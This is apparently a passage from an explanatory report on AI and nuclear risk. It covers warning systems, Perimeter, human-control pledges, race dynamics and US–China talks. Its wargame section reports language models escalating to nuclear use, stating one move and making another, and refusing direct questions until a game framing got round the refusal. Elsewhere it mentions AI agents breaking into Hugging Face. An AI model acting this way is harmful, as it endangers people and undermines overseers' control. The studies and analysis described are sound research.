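As in target identification, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real attacks. If detection fell to 90% while false alarms fell tenfold, an alarm would be real about 8% of the time, and one attack in ten would come without warning. A country with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked, can accept the risk of a missed attack more easily than one whose missiles might all be destroyed on the ground. It can wait for better evidence because its submarines would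 survive an attack.

### Scarce data and deliberate deception

Nobody can measure the rates in this example properly. No country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so nobody knows whether a system would catch 99% of such attacks. Developers have to rely on data from test flights, space launches and simulations, which may look quite different from hundreds of missiles launched in wartime.

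False alarms are easier to count, but they are supposed to be very rare. To be 95% confident that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without one. Confirming the tenfold improvement would take more than 800 years. Testers can replay old sensor recordings much faster than real time, but these include only clouds, rockets and faults that have already occurred.

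These estimates are even less reliable when an enemy is trying to deceive the system. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime covers only accidental errors, but an enemy will look for the inputs the system handles worst. The enemy may use decoys to make the system detect missiles that don't exist, or disguise a real launch as a harmless one. A model that is very accurate on average can still fail every time against a trick its developers never considered.

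Deepfakes could mislead the people interpreting a nuclear warning. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, some Indian news outlets repeated a fake video of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Writing that story did not require AI, but AI could produce a matching video, documents and hundreds of fake witnesses within an hour.

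Deepfakes can also make people doubt the truth. If a president says on television that a missile launch was an accident, the other side may dismiss the video as a fake. Governments therefore need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on recognising a face or voice. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has carried written messages since 1963. Writing was originally chosen to avoid misunderstandings, but an encrypted link of this kind is also much harder to fake than a video. Such a link only helps if leaders use it before they act on what they have seen elsewhere.

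### Language models in wargames

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

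GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. That model once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and to build up their armed forces. Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept, and all the models they used are now obsolete.

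For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

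At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

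GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. It reached all-out war twice, both times because a random accident that Payne had built into the game escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model surrendered or made a concession, even when losing badly. Threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. The games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a threat to the government's survival, which may explain some of the difference.

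These percentages don't measure the chance that a model would recommend nuclear war in real life. Payne's rules reward escalation. On each turn, territory shifts towards whichever side took the more severe action, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a model that makes concessions almost always loses territory. The prompts also told the models that they were leaders who worried about looking weak, and in some games that their opportunity might not come again. Still, the rules didn't force any model to escalate. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games and lost.

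The study also had no human players for comparison, and people can be fairly aggressive in such games. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which officers, officials and academics discovered a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Those games had different rules, so the figures aren't comparable, but they make it hard to assume that a human baseline would be zero.

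Later studies give another reason for caution, because small changes in the question can reverse the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in a board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent had none and couldn't retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate in English runs from 40% to 93%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

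Touchent presented the question as a game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. Launching was always the winning move, and the prompt did not mention casualties. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend launching in a realistic crisis, but they show that a test in English can miss how a model behaves in another language.

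*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, in which eight models were asked for advice on real countries. They gave about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the 76 escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini was the most likely to choose nuclear use, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

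Each question was asked five times with the options in a different order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This might reflect good role-play or a stereotype from the training data, but the test can't show which because it has no correct answers.

Other researchers are cautious about what such experiments show. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to test theories of international relations, but explicitly doesn't aim to show that the models behave like human leaders or states. An army would also use its own model, instructions and data, so its results could differ.

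The inconsistency probably matters more than any single rate of nuclear use. A real leader has a deadline, and his staff must write the question in some language and list the options in some order. If those choices can change the advice, an adviser who asks once may get a confident answer without knowing that a second attempt would have produced the opposite one. Asking repeatedly would expose some of this inconsistency, but a model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong.

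### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, in case an American attack killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. It came into service in the mid-1980s, and a Russian missile commander said in 2011 that it still existed. According to published accounts, it works like this:

1. Leaders or senior officers switch the system on, probably during a crisis.
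2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation, shaking of the ground and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it can't, it passes the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers can fire special rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they fly overhead.

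Perimeter is therefore only partly automatic, and it doesn't need AI. It could make war less likely, because a Soviet leader who saw an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would not have triggered it, because no bomb had exploded. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it did little to deter the United States.

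Much depends on the people in the bunker. They would know that there had been an explosion and that Moscow was silent, but a terrorist bomb and a communications failure could also cause this. If a machine replaced these people, nobody could ask whether something other than an attack had happened.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need an AI-based system similar to Perimeter. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave so little time between warning and impact that an attack would destroy the command system before a President could decide. A system with responses chosen in advance could act in time, and an enemy who knew this would have less reason to attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) treat the proposal as defensive, like Perimeter, but worry that the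 same technology could support aggression.

The problem Lowther and McGiffin describe is real, but automation is a poor solution. A surprise attack might kill the President, but it could hardly destroy every American submarine at sea, and a surviving successor could order retaliation hours later. The United States can also harden its communications and add more backups. At the rates in the earlier example, a system that was always switched on and acted on warnings alone would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 27 years on average. A system that waits for an explosion, as Perimeter does, avoids most of these mistakes, but it no longer needs to react within minutes.

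### Threats backed by a machine

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten others. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away his steering wheel is more likely to win, because the other driver can see that he can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that handing the launch decision to a computer could make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way.

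They tested this on two samples of the British public (800 people in 2023 and about 1,060 in 2024) and on 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the others, he explicitly threatened a nuclear attack, with either a person or an AI system controlling the launch. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO ignored the threat, and said whether Britain should ignore it.

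In the first public sample, people thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely when a computer controlled it than when Putin did. The share who strongly opposed defying him was 20% with the automated threat and 11% with the human one. The MPs reacted much less:

| MPs' answers | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
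| Average estimated chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The small difference in the MPs' estimates between the two explicit threats could easily be due to chance. But the automated threat made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Russia than the human-controlled one did. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, or thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

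Their 2026 article summarises the study as showing that automated threats were more credible, which is true of the public samples but not clearly of the MPs. The evidence from the public was also weaker when the wording was less dramatic. In the first survey, people read that a computer would make the final decision. The second survey left that sentence out, and people still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

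Respondents were also told that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on, which the agencies might not be able to do in a real crisis. Putin could announce an automatic system that doesn't exist, or secretly keep a way to stop a real one, so NATO would have reason to suspect a bluff. Most MPs would not take part in the decision, and their answers to a hypothetical question had no consequences for them. The study is reasonable evidence that automation could tempt a government, but it doesn't show that the threat would work.

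Such a threat could also backfire. In the first survey, both kinds of explicit threat increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. The public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, which might frighten an opponent but should also worry the country that owns the system.

### Promises of human control

Human control means that a person decides whether to use a weapon. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. McGuire recalls in ChinaTalk that when he suggested such a statement in 2021, some defence officials found it odd that anyone would think it necessary.

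The American commitment is unusually broad because the word "informing" extends it to the preparation of warnings and options as well as the order to fire. But the review doesn't define which actions are critical, and an administration can change its policy without asking Congress.

Congress has since put part of the principle into law. The 2025 defence act's policy statement on AI and nuclear safeguards covers the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's nuclear decisions, but sets no penalty or technical test. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in 2023 that would have gone further by banning federal money for systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

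On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had worked for about two years to get such a statement from China, which rarely makes commitments about its nuclear forces. Pranay Vaddi, who then worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, only a sign that both countries had the same intention. The statement is much narrower than the American policy because it covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the information behind that decision. The two governments' talks on AI in 2026 could in principle add more detail.

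A year later, in November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it in December by a similar margin. The resolution, which isn't legally binding, calls on nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that people will control these systems and that AI will not start a nuclear attack by itself.

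The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution. The three Western countries can hardly have objected to human control itself, since they had already promised it. Opponents can argue that the resolution dwells on risks when AI could also prevent false alarms, and that it asks governments to discuss systems they have good reasons to keep secret. These are fair points about the details, but a government that already has a policy of human control would lose little by supporting a non-binding request to publish one. After this vote, a treaty looks unlikely any time soon.

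Russia's position is less clear. Jensen and colleagues count it among seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form, along with the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on their list. Schwartz and Horowitz list only the American, Chinese, British and French commitments. Russia's published nuclear doctrine says that the President decides on the use of nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention AI or explain how the President's authority fits with Perimeter. Moscow could argue that Perimeter keeps humans in control because leaders switch it on and officers fire the rockets.

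### A person in charge can still be misled

Under all these commitments, a President could still make the decision himself on the basis of false information. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and shows him a map with 40 missiles and the words "attack confirmed, 97%". He is free to reject this conclusion, but he has only a few minutes and can't see how the software reached it. People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions, which makes him even less likely to reject it.

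Combining the data can also undo the safeguard of checking one kind of sensor against another. If one model cleans up both sets of data before anyone sees them, a mistake in that model could produce two false signals that agree. Petrov had doubts partly because he knew that the satellites showed only five missiles and that the radars had confirmed none. A screen that showed him only a combined score might have hidden both facts.

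Software that advises on a response can also mislead by leaving out the option of waiting, ranking a strike first, or summarising a cautious intelligence report without its doubts. The President still makes the decision, but the software changes what he thinks his options are. The Nuclear Threat Initiative questions whether human control means much if AI speeds up events to the point that leaders have to rely on it to keep pace.

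Acting on intelligence without checking it properly has already had terrible results in conventional war. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. An air force can investigate such a strike and change its procedures before the next one, but a government that mistakenly launched nuclear weapons at another nuclear power might not get that chance.

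Designers can reduce the danger fairly simply by showing satellite and radar results separately, labelling anything a model has inferred, and keeping at least one route from sensor to officer that doesn't pass through the same software. Crews can practise with false alarms so that rejecting one doesn't feel like disobedience. These measures take time to carry out in a crisis and are of limited use if the plan requires a launch within ten minutes. A policy of waiting for more evidence would do more to preserve human control than any on-screen labelling.

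### Why nobody can check the promises

Arms-control inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and hard to hide. Whether a computer can fire them without a human command depends on software, which an operator can change in minutes. A country could show inspectors a version that requires a human command, then install one that does not after they leave. Even an honest country would be reluctant to open its nuclear command system to a rival, since the inspection might reveal a flaw the rival could exploit.

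A visible human operator doesn't prove much either, because the human in the loop might be an officer with half an hour to question a recommendation or one with three seconds to press a button he has orders to press. If AI influences a decision through ordinary intelligence reports, inspectors could examine the whole launch system and find no AI in it.

Without full inspection, states can still help by publishing which tasks they will never give to AI, explaining how they test the AI they use for other tasks, and letting each other's officers observe exercises. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks, call China's 2024 statement a valuable first step. Such steps wouldn't catch a government determined to cheat, but most governments have a selfish reason to keep their promises about AI, because they would face retaliation if an automatic system misfired.

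## Why states race and how racing raises nuclear risk

A government that wants AI to help interpret missile warnings has good reason to test it slowly, but that becomes harder if it thinks a rival is about to deploy similar software. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state acts to feel safer, which makes another state feel less safe, and the second state's response leaves both worse off.

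### Why both sides adopt early

Suppose states A and B must each choose between putting AI into their warning and targeting systems now and testing it for several more years. Each cell in the table lists A's result first, then B's, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B waits | B adopts early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A adopts early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by adopting early whether B waits (4 instead of 3) or also adopts early (2 instead of 1). The same reasoning applies to B, so both adopt early and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both waited.

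The result depends on how much a head start is worth. If untested AI worked so badly that adopting it alone was worth only 2.5, A would wait if it expected B to wait. In 1978, Robert Jervis made this point about weapons in general. Evidence that military AI makes serious mistakes can therefore reduce the pressure to adopt it, provided both governments believe the evidence.

States also make this choice repeatedly, so they can punish each other for cheating. Suppose the numbers are yearly amounts, and A and B agree to wait for ten years. If either catches the other cheating, it adopts AI too for the rest of the period. The cheating state gains 1 a year until it is caught and loses 1 a year after that. It loses 8 overall if it is caught after one year, but gains 2 if it is caught after six. An agreement to hold back is therefore much more likely to last if each side can detect cheating quickly.

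### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

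A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, lowering s only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

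The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster in this case and three others:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

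The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other. It is also safer when they differ more in capability, because a team then gains little speed by cutting precautions. The race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because teams have a reason to take more risk if they know they are weak, or if they are leading and see a rival close behind.

The model fits military AI only loosely. It has one finish line and one prize, whereas armies adopt many systems over many years. An army also suffers from its own faulty targeting software, which gives it a reason to be careful even during a race. The teams in the model also can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could make trust harder to build, and in the ten-year example restraint depends on detecting cheating. It is hard for inspectors to check whether a rival is keeping its promise without also learning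 how good its AI is.

### Advances nobody can count

Satellites can photograph missile silos, so each side can roughly estimate the other's strength. But because a method of breaking a cipher fits in a small file, a government can't count its rival's methods, and the rival can't prove that it has none.

A government also cannot show off a code-breaking method without losing it, though it can parade a missile and still use it later. In 1927 British ministers published decrypted Soviet telegrams to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, and the Soviet Union switched to a system that Britain could not read. In the Second World War, the British sometimes hid their code-breaking by sending a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they had learned about from decrypted messages, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it.

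The American warning of 2 December 2026 didn't identify the weaknesses that AI companies had found, so a cautious official in Moscow or Beijing would have to consider that the Americans might already be able to read some of his country's messages.

His first response would probably be harmless, such as replacing keys and algorithms. The danger would come in a crisis, when leaders who suspected that an enemy was reading their orders might also fear that it knew where their missiles were. (Code-breaking can also calm a crisis, if it shows a government that its rival isn't preparing to attack.)

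AI makes such advances even harder to detect from outside. A nuclear weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, but the attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES cost roughly $100,000 each in model usage.

### When striking first looks cheaper

Fear of losing its weapons could lead a state to start a war. Suppose a state expects to lose F if it strikes first, mainly through retaliation by the enemy weapons it fails to destroy, and S if the enemy strikes first. If the probability that the enemy will strike first is q, the state's expected loss from waiting is qS, since it loses nothing if no attack comes. A state that cares only about its own losses therefore strikes when qS is greater than F.

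If S is 100 and F is 60, the state strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If better tracking lets it destroy more of the enemy's weapons, F might fall to 30, which would lower the threshold to 30%. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 40% would wait in the first case and strike in the second.

The enemy can do the same calculation. Suppose F is 30 for both sides, and each thinks the other is 20% likely to attack. One side moves some bombers as a precaution, so the other raises its estimate to 25% and puts its crews on alert. The first side sees the alert and raises its estimate to 31%, which is high enough for it to strike. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If F were 60, neither side would be close to striking.

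The calculation leaves out a leader's options other than striking and waiting, such as moving weapons to safety or telephoning the other side. It also ignores the leader's reluctance to kill millions of people. F is probably close to S between large nuclear powers, because a few dozen surviving warheads could destroy a country's main cities. AI would make a first strike attractive only if it helped an attacker find or disable almost all of the other side's nuclear weapons.

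### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

China has more than 600 warheads. If an attacker destroyed 90% of 600, 60 would survive. Schwartz and Horowitz write that China is on course for about 1,500 by 2035. If an attacker destroyed 90% of those, 150 would survive. A country that fears AI will make its weapons easier to track can therefore build more so that more survive, which is one way AI could speed up an ordinary arms race.

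Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater and light doesn't travel far in it, so navies mostly listen for submarines. AI can help pick out a faint engine tone among the sounds of ships, waves and whales, and combine recordings from many microphones, but it can't recover a sound that has faded completely into the background noise.

Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, an area about the size of Canada. If an underwater drone can detect it from 5 kilometres away, watching the whole area takes about 127,000 drones. If AI doubled that range, it would still take about 32,000. An attacker who found the submarine and then lost it for a day would have to search a circle of about 181,000 square kilometres if the submarine could travel at 10 kilometres an hour.

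A better method is to wait near a port and follow a submarine out. In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic for more than 40 days. The Soviet navy later built quieter boats and kept more of them near home. Information from John Walker, an American sailor who sold the Soviets the keys to US Navy cipher machines, may have helped. So submarines have been vulnerable before, but their owners could fix the problem.

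An attacker must also find all the submarines at about the same time. If ten are at sea and it has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is about 35%. This assumes the chances are independent, but a new type of sensor might find all of them. Britain normally keeps only one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker would usually need to find just that one. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that future AI could make the oceans "transparent". There is no public evidence that anyone can do this yet, though a navy that could would keep it secret.

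Mobile missiles are easier to see but can move quickly. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher and an attacking warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 50 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be up to 25 kilometres away by then. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, covering everywhere the launcher could be takes about 39 warheads. If the warhead arrives in 10 minutes, four or five are enough. AI that tracks the launcher continuously helps most if the attacker can also redirect the weapon in flight.

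In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and related targets, but an official American survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors are much better now, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that this improvement and more accurate weapons were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Software like Maven can search images far faster than people can, but AI can also help the defender place decoys and move launchers when no satellite is overhead.

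Disabling command would lower F too, by stopping the order to retaliate, though it would do little against submarines.

This evidence suggests that large submarine forces will still be able to retaliate for the foreseeable future. Small forces of mobile missiles are at greater risk, especially those close to an enemy's aircraft. But Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND pointed out in 2018 that AI's effect on nuclear stability may depend as much on what rivals think it can do as on what it can do. A government that wrongly believes an enemy can find its missiles may give field commanders the authority to launch, or plan to fire as soon as it gets a warning.

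### Is there a race?

American leaders talk as if there is a race. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we must stay ahead", and President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent also wrongly claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The GTG-1002 group used Claude, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

Chinese leaders speak more often of cooperation, but a 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. American officials give much the same reason for using Maven.

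The spending figures are less clear. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China, and most private investment is for commercial products. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year, about 1.3% of its total request. China doesn't publish a comparable figure.

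Some researchers therefore reject the term "AI arms race". In 2019 Heather Roff objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, so comparing it to a weapon is misleading. Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small for an arms race in the usual sense. But he worried that competition would make armed forces skimp on testing. The Pentagon's decision to halve the staff of its weapons-testing office makes that worry look reasonable, whatever the reason for the cut.

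In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian criticises the common American belief that China is about to overtake the United States. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. It trains many scientists, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

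Her argument is persuasive about the most capable models but less reassuring about armed forces, since a drone or a program that sorts radar images doesn't need the best model. China could be well behind in frontier AI and still use AI widely in its military. A security dilemma also doesn't require a close race, because a government that overestimates its rival will hurry anyway.

"Race" is a fair description of how the two governments adopt military AI and how companies compete to build better models. The evidence for a nuclear AI race is much weaker, because nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon.

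### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are practical to control because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. By November 2026, the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

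Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to prevent this by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and that China threatened countermeasures.

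China can also apply pressure. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the suspension was due to expire later that month.

Supporters of chip controls think a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that how far these companies can slow down depends on their lead over China. This is plausible if they use the time for safety work. But the controls also give Chinese leaders a reason to treat AI as a contest they must win, and to build their own chips. Bessent said China was buying few H200s and was probably many years behind. If China is not that far behind, the controls will lose their effect sooner than he expects.

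### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state seemed likely to build AI powerful enough to dominate all the others, or to lose control of its AI, its rivals would act to stop it. They could spy on the project, corrupt the training, attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. If every state expects this, none will make a bid for dominance. Their name for this deterrence is "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the situation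 fairly well. To make it more stable, they want states to agree on which responses are more serious than others, build data centres away from cities and be more open about their projects.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear attack is obvious once it has happened, and the victim then retaliates, whereas here a state would attack because of something its rival might be about to achieve. Jason Ross Arnold has objected that rivals may be unable to see how far a project has progressed, so they could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also doubted that the arrangement would be stable.

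In the first-strike formula, let S now be the harm a state expects if its rival wins the AI race, and F the harm it expects from sabotaging the rival's project, including any retaliation. If F is 30 and S is 100, sabotage is worthwhile when the chance that the rival is about to win is above 30%. But a state that believes the winner of the race wins everything might put S at 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 3%, so that almost any rumour could justify an attack.

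Sabotage might not achieve much, because engineers keep backup copies of a partly trained model and can resume training elsewhere. Bombing a data centre would do more damage, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear-armed state. After the attack on Hugging Face, a government whose data centre was attacked would also have to consider whether a rival had ordered it or somebody's AI agents had got out of control.

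Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival's project, and fear of sabotage might even persuade a government to be more open. But keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage depends on accurate knowledge of secret projects, which governments are least likely to have during a race.

### The US–China talks

The United States and China began formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons,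 but the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for telling each other about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government promised it "in November". The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would have to share.

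In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggested a possible rule under which the US and China would notify each other if an AI agent got into computer systems in either country without permission. Both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report such incidents, and they would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

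*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the countries to ensure AI "remains under human control".

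VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would also have to decide what counts as a "major" military action. If that means launching a war, the agreement wouldn't affect the thousands of strikes Maven helps plan during one. There is also no public report of a separate meeting of the AI dialogue in November.

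Ordinary military contacts have made more visible progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington for two days in early November to discuss crisis communications, and that another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. These talks could help if an autonomous ship or drone caused an incident near Taiwan, though they aren't mainly about AI.

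### Declarations and inspections

Many countries have endorsed general promises about military AI. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible use of military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, though not China or Russia. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the countries attending endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. These declarations can help officers agree on what good testing looks like, but they aren't legally binding and none includes inspections.

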